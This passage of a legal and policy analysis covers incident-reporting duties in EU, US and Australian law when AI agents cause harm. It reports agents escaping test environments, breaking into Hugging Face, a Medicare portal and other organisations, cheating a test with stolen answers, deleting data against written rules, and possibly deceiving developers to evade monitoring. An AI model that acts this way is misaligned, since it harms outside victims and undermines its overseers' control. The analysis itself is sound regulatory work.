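The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It used them on 24 August to send its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

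In early September, after the wiki story, the Commission publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific advisers about the requests. One topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the office also asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

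On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the story, adds that the AI Office's requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

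Euronews used the word "investigating". That day, Virkkunen said only that the office had "started enforcing these rules, and sent Requests for Information", and she named neither company. The first requests went to more than 30 companies, so receiving one did not mean that the office suspected a company of anything. It is not clear whether the requests about the two incidents were part of the August round or came later.

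Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a request for information as the first of three powers that the office can use in sequence. Companies that do not answer, or answer misleadingly, can face fines. Proceedings over a suspected infringement are a separate legal step. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets rules for those proceedings on preliminary findings and a company's right to respond.

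To an outside observer, the AI Office's requests have so far been the more productive part of the Act. The Office can ask how a company contains its agents without proving that an incident met the definition in Article 3(49). But it can only ask about incidents it knows of, and outside researchers had to reveal the RubyGems incident.

### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The definition has four categories:

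1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become reality.
3. A developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or injures somebody.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get round that developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

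California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

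The first three categories require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody was injured, so none of these categories covers the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena therefore test the incident against the three elements of the fourth category.

The first element the law requires is deception aimed at the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. One agent encrypted an archive before making it public, which suggests concealment, but it may have been hiding the contents from Hugging Face or passers-by rather than from OpenAI.

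The second element is easier to meet. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure the agents' hacking skills inside a closed environment, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. A developer could object that any hacking test involves prompting a model to get around controls, but accepting that argument would excuse almost anything a model did during such a test.

Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make its actions more dangerous, so greater hacking skill alone does little to show that the element is met.

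There is a reasonable counterargument, because the third element concerns risk and the agents did two of the things on California's list: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. A model that does this to an AI company during a test might later do it to a hospital or a power grid. Still, the law requires the incident to demonstrate a *materially increased* risk, and OpenAI could say that it already knew its models were good at hacking.

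OpenAI would have owed a report only if all three elements were met, and it could plausibly have disputed at least two. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, without the kind of inquiry a report is supposed to start. This is the most serious fault in the fourth category, because only that category allows a state to learn of a problem before somebody gets hurt.

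Whether a developer must report an incident can depend heavily on the outcome. Anthropic might have had to report the false police tip as a loss of control if officers acting on it had injured an innocent suspect. But Anthropic could have argued that the officers caused the injury, since the American definition lacks the EU's phrase "directly or indirectly". It might also have argued that Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, was not a frontier model.

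### Deadlines and contents

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover any of the 2026 incidents. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. This shorter deadline will make no difference to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if the developer concludes that it does not meet the Act's definition. The same is true of Illinois's SB 315, since it uses the same four categories.

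Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require reports to include little more than the incident's date and a brief summary. California also requires developers to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved their internal use of a model. A state official reading such a report about the Hugging Face incident might learn that agents had escaped from a test, but not how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, or how long OpenAI took to notice.

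California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company that learned from an incident that its test environment was weak might include this in its next summary. But the summary covers the company's own assessment of its risks, so it may leave out an incident the company considers minor.

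### Why PocketOS owes nothing

PocketOS did not train a frontier model, so the state laws would not require it to report a loss of any size. Anthropic, the model's developer, had no duty to report either, because the deletion injured nobody and did not involve deceiving Anthropic. Federal bills on frontier AI might eventually add duties for developers, but none has become law.

The result in Europe would be similar. Car rental software is not high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply to a European PocketOS even after 2027. Article 55 covers the model's provider, Anthropic, which would have to report only if the temporary loss of bookings counted as serious harm to property. Any reporting duties a European PocketOS had under NIS2 and the GDPR would not depend on whether AI was involved.

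Placing the duty on developers makes some sense, because they can fix a fault that affects thousands of customers, and a small business may not know why its agent misbehaved. But this works only if developers find out what their models do once customers are using them. Suppose a California hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model, and the agent changes a patient's dose without permission, killing the patient. The developer may have to report a loss of control that caused a death, but SB 53 does not require the hospital to tell the developer about it. The hospital may have to report the death to health regulators, who might record it as a medication error.

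## Who must report when the agent harms another organisation

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, most disclosure laws require the victim to report it. The wording of the main laws makes it fairly clear that the agent's operator usually doesn't have to tell anyone, not even the victim.

| Law | Words that decide who reports | Who that is after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "the controller shall" notify | The organisation in charge of the data before the agent arrived |
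| NIS2 | "the provision of their services" | The organisation whose services suffered |
| SEC rule | "a registrant's information systems" | The listed company whose systems were at risk |
| California's breach statute | "owns or licenses" the data | The business the data came from |
| Australia's Privacy Act | "holds" the personal information | The organisation the data came from |

Legislators had a good reason to place the reporting duty on the victim. Intruders were criminals who would not report themselves, so the victim was the only party a regulator could expect to hear from. The operator of an AI agent, by contrast, has a registered address, a legal department and usually the best record of what happened.

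Suppose an AI company's agent gets out of a test on 1 June and enters the network of a Belgian haulage firm with 30 employees. It copies a price list and the names and phone numbers of 2,000 customers. The AI company finds the intrusion in its logs on 10 June, investigates, and tells the haulage firm on 10 August. The haulage firm has until 13 August to notify the Belgian regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the customers at risk. The AI company has missed no deadline, unless the AI Act's rules for the most capable models apply to it. If the agent had copied only the price list, the haulage firm would have nothing to report either, because the list is not personal data and the firm is too small for NIS2.

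The haulage firm also needs information from the AI company to write its report. The risk to the customers depends on whether the agent kept the names, passed them on or deleted them, and only the AI company's logs can show which it did.

Sometimes a third organisation holds the agent's logs. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The lab was running the agent and Google had built the model, but breach laws did not clearly require either to warn the three companies.

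### Does the operator become a controller?

The GDPR might still apply to the operator if the copied data are stored on its servers, because storing data counts as processing. The AI company chose to run the test, chose the agent's tools and controls the servers where the 2,000 names are now stored. If an agent is only a technical means, as the Spanish regulator holds, the AI company itself copied the names.

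An organisation becomes a controller by deciding what to use the data for, so the company could reply that it never decided to collect anybody's phone number and had no purpose for the data. That argument is fair for the first nine days, when nobody at the company knew about the names. It is much weaker after 10 June, because staff must then decide whether to delete the names, keep them as evidence or show them to outside investigators.

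Even so, the AI company would probably not have to report the original break-in under Article 33, because the agent broke through the haulage firm's security and that firm was the controller of the data at the time. The AI company's duty would start with a second failure, such as the agent posting the names on a public website. OpenAI's agents did something similar during the Hugging Face break-in when they copied private data into public datasets, though it is not clear that any of that data was personal.

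Article 14 of the GDPR may be more useful here. A controller that obtains personal data from somebody other than the people concerned must tell those people, within a month at the latest, who it is, what kinds of data it has and where the data came from. There are exceptions, for instance if contacting people would take disproportionate effort. A company that deletes the names at once could also say that it has no reason to keep them long enough to contact anybody, but it would be harder to justify not telling people if the company kept their names through a two-month investigation.

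All this assumes that the GDPR applies to the operator. An American company that runs a research test in America could argue that the GDPR does not cover the test, even if the company sells chatbots in Europe, because the test is not part of selling them.

California's statute requires a business that "maintains" personal information it does not own to notify the owner immediately after discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired it. Read literally, this could also cover an operator whose servers hold a victim's customer list. However, the legislature was evidently thinking of companies that store data for clients, and a court would probably read the provision that way.

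### Hugging Face and the German wiki

Hugging Face was better placed than most victims because its own staff caught the intrusion. Any duty to notify regulators or users about personal data belonged to Hugging Face. The holders of the four accounts that the agents entered on other services probably had the greatest need to hear from OpenAI, because they had little chance of otherwise connecting an odd login with a test at OpenAI.

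Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the public knows about the break-in only because both companies chose to disclose it. In *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she writes that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or a government. That may be too strong for the EU, where lawyers disagree about Article 55 of the AI Act, but it is a fair description of the American rules.

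The wiki's moderators could see every edit the agents made, but they did not know who was running the agents. Even if they had known, they would have had nothing to report under a breach law, because the agents are not known to have exposed personal data and a volunteer website with a handful of edits a year is not an essential service. Giving the moderators a reporting duty would not have helped either, since they had already spent weeks clearing up the pages and knew less than OpenAI did.

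### The Medicare portal

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November show where the delays in the Medicare case occurred. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Canberra time, which puts the agent's entry into the portal on 19 June.

| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
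| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear of it | About 19 September | 92 |

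OpenAI found the incident while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the difficulty of finding it may explain the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Under a 72-hour deadline starting the day its security team learned of the incident, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August.

The form of the notice caused further delay. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and spent the next few days checking whether the vulnerability was real. OpenAI did include the important facts, writing that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. That last detail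 supports the prime minister's statement that the agent wrote data to the server.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said that staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, but that with hindsight they should have gone directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI has also admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation (Fischer and Presta). With those findings, Services Australia could have started fixing the vulnerability in August.

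### Contracts and AI vendors

When an operator's agent enters another organisation's network, the two organisations usually have no contract. If they do, as when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, it is often a set of standard terms. These commonly forbid customers to break into the service but seldom explicitly require them to report a break-in. An operator's cyber insurance may require it to tell the insurer promptly about anything that could lead to a claim, but the insurer has no general duty to tell the victim.

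Contracts give more protection to an AI vendor's own customers. Suppose a dental practice rents a scheduling agent, and the vendor runs it on the practice's patient data. If the agent emails the patient list to the wrong supplier, the GDPR requires the vendor, as a processor, to notify the practice. Many American state laws also require a company that stores data for a client to tell the client about a breach.

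Suppose the same agent breaks into a neighbouring clinic's calendar while looking for an earlier appointment for a patient. As a processor, the vendor must notify the practice of breaches of the practice's own data, but that data is unaffected here. The vendor owes the neighbouring clinic no notice as a processor, because the clinic is not its customer.

The practice still has good reason to want to know, because it set the agent to work, the clinic may blame it, and it may have become the controller of whatever the agent copied. If the contract requires notice only of breaches of "customer data", the practice would not be told. A safer contract would require the vendor to report any access the agent was not supposed to have, whoever owns the system.

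### Consumer protection and "rogue" agents

American consumer protection law is more flexible because it forbids unfair and deceptive practices in general, regardless of whose systems an agent entered. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

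The FTC has breach notification rules for health apps and some financial firms, but no general rule. Its staff argued in a 2022 blog post that the FTC Act can in effect require disclosure, because a company that doesn't disclose a breach may prevent people from protecting themselves. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

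RubyGems would be a better test of this theory than Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents stole users' keys and OpenAI knew, its silence left those users with no reason to replace the keys. Neither condition has been established. OpenAI's silence about the wiki, by contrast, probably injured no consumer.

Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. This is too simple for several of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test, not to break into Hugging Face. Brinsa notes that PocketOS's agent broke its written safety rules, although it used only access that the company had left available to it. Ferguson's argument could still hold, because the FTC does not need to prove that a company intended an unfair practice. But as Brinsa says, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and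 no rule or court decision yet supports them.

The FTC's power to investigate may matter sooner. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The investigation reportedly includes METR, one of the nonprofits that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in, and covers incidents in which agents left their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The FTC can demand documents, and concealing an incident from it can be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a breach.

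Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could hold developers to the safety commitments they made at the White House in September. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, so a promise to disclose incidents could become enforceable even though no statute requires disclosure.

State attorneys general are using their states' consumer protection laws. Montana, California, Alabama and the group that Iowa joined have demanded information from OpenAI. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objects that legislators wrote these laws to catch companies that scam their customers, not companies that lose control of their software. It says OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the wiki or RubyGems incidents. The attorneys general have mostly asked about events the press had already reported.

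### Computer crime and lawsuits

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in a crime. It would have been one if a person had deliberately done the same things, but the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. In 1986 Congress replaced the word "knowingly" with "intentionally" in a central part of the statute to avoid punishing people who access someone else's files by accident. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents, though he agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of the people who made it (Zweifel-Keegan).

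A company's excuse weakens with each similar incident. OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had taken over an internal server, and a prosecutor could argue that it thereby accepted the risk of another escape. But accepting that risk seems closer to recklessness than intent, and recklessness about a break-in is generally not enough under the statute.

Changing the intent requirement in hacking laws would not create a duty to report. Those laws punish the break-in, and a company that fears prosecution has a reason to stay quiet, especially if the victim hasn't noticed the break-in.

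A victim can also sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that there are plausible grounds for a negligence claim against OpenAI, because it could have used a stronger test environment and monitored the agents more closely. A lawsuit would let Hugging Face demand OpenAI's internal records. Delangue has decided not to sue, citing a lack of resources, and has instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power.

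Negligence law sometimes requires people to disclose a danger before anyone sues them. Many American courts accept that someone who creates a continuing danger, such as a driver who spills oil on a road, must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, which can mean warning those at risk. This principle covers physical harm, so it might apply if an agent tampered with a hospital's infusion pumps. Courts would be more hesitant to apply it to stolen passwords, where the loss is usually financial.

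RubyGems' position in the summer of 2026 shows that a right to sue may be worth little at first. An American court can let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and demand records from internet companies to find out who the defendant is, but few volunteer projects can afford to do this.

### Australia's data breach scheme

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme covers government agencies and most businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million. An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm to any of those people is likely. If the organisation only suspects such a breach, it has 30 days to assess whether one occurred.

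SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the government did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information. The scheme therefore probably required nothing of Services Australia or OpenAI in the Medicare case. If the agent had read patient records, Services Australia would have had to consider notifying the patients. OpenAI might have come under the scheme for any copies it held, but only if those copies were lost or someone gained access to them.

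Australia's data breach scheme does not require an intruder to notify the victim. White reports that the country's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has said AI companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". That is a reasonable complaint about companies' general security duties, but it does not apply to notifying victims.

### What Australia has proposed

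Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). Australian hacking offences also depend on intent. The federal Criminal Code attributes the acts of an "employee, agent or officer" to a company, but as in California, it is unclear whether "agent" includes software.

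The inquiry became a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* goes beyond the Medicare portal to examine the government's readiness for AI risks in general. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

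The review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A version for AI agents could avoid the problem of intent, because the court would ask what precautions the company took. The company would still not have to tell anybody what had happened, unless Parliament made prompt notice part of the defence.

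Accepting the recommendations created no duty to report and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). On the same day, Albanese announced legislation that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and rapidly notify the government of incidents. It would also introduce a new regulator and significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

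The Medicare incident seems to have strengthened this plan more than it inspired it. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described a proposed reporting requirement on 18 September, about a day before the prime minister's office learned of the incident and almost a week before the public did. By November, ministers were citing the incident as a reason to act. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said mandatory reporting would ensure an immediate report when AI "goes rogue" (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

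Under the plan as announced, notices would go to the regulator. That would have worked in the Medicare case, where the victim was part of the government, if the regulator had called Services Australia the same day. A private victim would depend on the regulator to pass on the warning, because ministers have not said that the developer must contact the victim directly. The duty would also apply only to frontier AI companies, so an Australian retailer whose AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's network would still have no duty under the plan to tell the supplier.

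## Near misses and malfunctions that hurt nobody

If PocketOS's cloud provider had asked a person to confirm the deletion, an engineer would have refused and the car rental firms would have kept their bookings. PocketOS would then have had nothing to report under almost any disclosure law, even though the agent would have made the same mistake with the same token.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. EU cybersecurity law lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, while the American law on critical infrastructure excludes them. The regulators of medical devices, self-driving cars and aircraft require reports of many events that injured nobody, but their rules apply to an AI agent only if it is part of one of those products or activities.

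*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as a token that can delete far more than anyone realises. A situation arises when the flaw combines with outside circumstances, for instance when an agent that can find the token starts work. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that caused harm. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents, which they say is consistent with safety science, but most breach laws cover only harm events.

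### Voluntary reports in the EU

Article 6 of NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or "did not materialise" (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, 2022). An event therefore counts whether a safeguard stopped it or the organisation was lucky. The definition does not mention attackers, so it covers an agent stopped by a confirmation prompt as well as a hacker stopped by a firewall.

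Article 30 of NIS2 lets organisations covered by the directive report near misses, threats and minor incidents to their national authority or response team. Organisations outside the directive may report near misses too. The Belgian haulage firm with 30 employees could therefore report that an AI company's agent had tried and failed to enter its network, and the AI company could report it too.

The authorities must keep the information in a voluntary report confidential, and the report cannot create obligations that the organisation would not otherwise have had. These protections do not prevent criminal investigations, so an AI company that reports its agent's attempted break-in could still be prosecuted. Authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

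Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows anyone, including manufacturers, to report near misses that could have affected a product's security. They may also report flaws and threats before anything goes wrong. According to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, reporting does not in itself increase anyone's liability, but the company could still be liable for what its agent did. Like most of the Act, Article 15 does not apply until December 2027.

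Article 19(2) of DORA (Springlex, 2022) lets financial firms report "significant cyber threats" that they consider relevant to the financial system, their users or their clients. These are threats that could lead to a major incident; DORA does not use the term "near miss". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (European Commission, 2025) specifies what such a report must contain, including which thresholds the threat would have met if it had materialised and what the firm did to prevent that.

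If an employee of the Austrian bank had stopped the payment agent just before it resent 9,000 payments, the bank could have given its regulator a useful report, with estimates of the downtime and cost and an account of what the employee noticed. But the form also has fields for changes in "threat activity" and, where applicable, technical traces of an intrusion. These fields suit an attack by a hacker better than a malfunction in the bank's own software, so a bank might reasonably conclude that the form was not meant for this kind of incident.

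The GDPR does not cover near misses. If a filter stops an agent from publishing customer files, no personal data breach has occurred, so the controller does not have to report the event or even record it in its breach register.

### Imminent danger in American law

CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system or its information. Congress wrote this exclusion into the statute, so CISA cannot remove it in the final rule, which Mascellino described as awaiting White House review. A power company whose agent nearly shut down a substation would not have to report this under CIRCIA, although it could tell CISA voluntarily.

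Federal agencies follow a different statute, which defines an incident much more broadly. The definition includes an event that imminently jeopardises a system without lawful authority, and an actual or imminently threatened violation of security or acceptable use policies. If an agency told its agent to stay off the internet and the agent went online anyway, that would be an incident even if the agent did nothing harmful there. This definition fits misbehaviour without data loss better than any other in American security law, but it applies only to the government's own systems and those that others run for it.

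### What developers do with near misses

The AI Act does not mention near misses. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models does so in three places, according to Hennis:

- Measure 1.3 requires a developer to reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages severe risks, if a serious incident or near miss suggests that those risks are no longer acceptable.
- Measure 2.1 requires it to draw on information about near misses when identifying risks.
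- Measure 7.6 treats near misses as possible grounds for updating the report on a model that the developer gives to the AI Office.

None of these measures requires a developer to report the near miss itself, though the AI Office may still learn of one indirectly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must give the office complete, unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and must record the reasons for each change. But a developer that decides a near miss does not alter its view of the risks may have no update to send. The developer makes that judgement alone, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

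A developer can report more than it must. OpenAI's report on the German wiki may have been voluntary in effect. Hennis notes that the Commission did not name the provision under which OpenAI filed the report. But the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they will take.

### How many voluntary reports arrive

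Published figures rarely separate near misses from other voluntary reports. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Cyber Threat Landscape and Actions Taken in Belgium* (2026) records 635 notifications in 2025, almost 70 percent more than in 2024. The centre attributes the rise partly to new legal duties and partly to companies' greater willingness to report voluntarily. According to its *Quarterly Cyber Threat Report (QCTR) Event*, almost half of the notifications came from organisations that NIS2 does not cover. Some concerned attempted intrusions, probably the closest thing to near misses in the Belgian figures.

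The NCSC's *National Cyber Security Centre Annual Report 2025* records 64,733 voluntary reports of cyber incidents in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, in 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure filed only 222 reports under a legal duty that began that April. This comparison makes voluntary reporting look more effective than it is, because anybody in Switzerland can report a scam email, while the duty covers only serious events at a small group of organisations.

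ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives a total of 3,383 major incidents in the EU financial sector, or 0.18 for each firm covered by DORA. Only 10 percent were related to cybersecurity, and the main causes were system failures and external events. An incident in which an AI agent broke its own bank's payment service would therefore not be unusual among these mandatory reports.

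Incidents without a malicious cause may be much less common in voluntary reports than in mandatory ones. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team writes that voluntary reports there involve malicious acts far more often than mandatory reports do. One likely reason is that a company finds it more embarrassing to report that its own agent nearly deleted the customer database than that it repelled a hacker. If Austria is typical, voluntary systems will receive few of the near misses that matter most for agents. But Lendl also warns that countries may report so differently that adding their figures together is misleading, so relying heavily on the Austrian pattern would be unwise.

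### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report a malfunction that injured nobody if a recurrence "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after becoming aware of the malfunction, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

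Suppose an insulin pump contains an agent that sets each dose from the patient's blood sugar readings. The agent misinterprets a faulty sensor and prepares ten times the usual dose, but the patient happens to see the screen and stops the pump. The agent had permission to set doses, exposed no data and hurt nobody, so no breach law applies. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction to the FDA, because the same mistake could kill a patient who was asleep. Arguing that most patients would notice in time would not excuse it from reporting, since FDA guidance treats serious injury as likely if the chance is more than remote.

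Manufacturers and importers must report medical device malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but they do not have to report a malfunction that a nurse caught in time. The FDA still receives more than two million device reports a year, including those about deaths and injuries.

Most agents in a hospital are not medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative support, including billing and appointment schedules, from the legal definition of a device. If the Sacramento hospital's scheduling agent deleted 620 appointments, the FDA's rule would not apply, even though a missed chemotherapy session can do more harm than many device malfunctions.

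Some agents are harder to classify. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it for, and marketing is important evidence of that intent. An agent sold to calculate chemotherapy doses is probably a device, although Congress excluded some software that gives doctors recommendations they can check for themselves. A hospital might instead connect a general-purpose agent to its prescribing system. If the developer never offered the agent for treating patients, it could argue that it had not made a medical device and had no malfunction to report.

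The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers near misses because its definition of a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health. The AI Act's definition of the same term lacks those words. A European manufacturer would therefore have to report the insulin pump's error as a serious incident under the device rules, even though it would not be one under the AI Act.

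### Self-driving cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital or set off an airbag. For fully automated cars, it must also report lesser crashes every month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

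A company does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash. If a van hits a stationary robotaxi and dents it badly enough, the robotaxi company must report the crash, even if the van's driver was entirely at fault. This avoids the disputes that can arise under the AI Act, which requires a likely causal link between the AI system and the harm. However, the regulator also receives many reports of crashes in which the software worked properly.

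The order still covers only crashes. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, its operator may have to include the crash in its next monthly report, but the operator does not have to report a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo after a media report showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The order had not required Waymo to report the incident because the car had not crashed.

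California's first rules for testing self-driving cars, adopted in 2014, required companies to report each year how often the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, even if no crash followed. Under an equivalent rule for other AI agents, organisations would report how often employees stopped an agent from doing something dangerous. That number would depend on how cautious the employees were, just as a nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one.

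Neither set of rules covers an agent just because a transport company uses it. For example, the automated-driving order does not apply if a haulage firm's planning agent sends a human-driven lorry towards a bridge too low for it.

### Aviation in Europe

European aviation law comes closest to a general duty to report near misses. Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other people must report the types of occurrence on an official list. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which normally has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The same people may report other safety concerns voluntarily.

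The list includes using incorrect data to calculate an aircraft's performance, if this endangered the aircraft or could have. Suppose an airline's planning agent understates the weight of an aircraft by ten tonnes. The aircraft uses more of the runway than expected, but takes off and lands safely. The captain must report the error, even though the agent had permission to prepare the figures and the passengers noticed nothing.

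The organisation must then analyse the occurrence. If it identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary findings within 30 days of the report and, in principle, its final findings within three months. The regulation also generally bars employers from punishing an employee for a reported mistake, unless it involved wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

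### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to use it because they would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports, in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA was suitable because it had no power to punish pilots and had the expertise to understand their reports.

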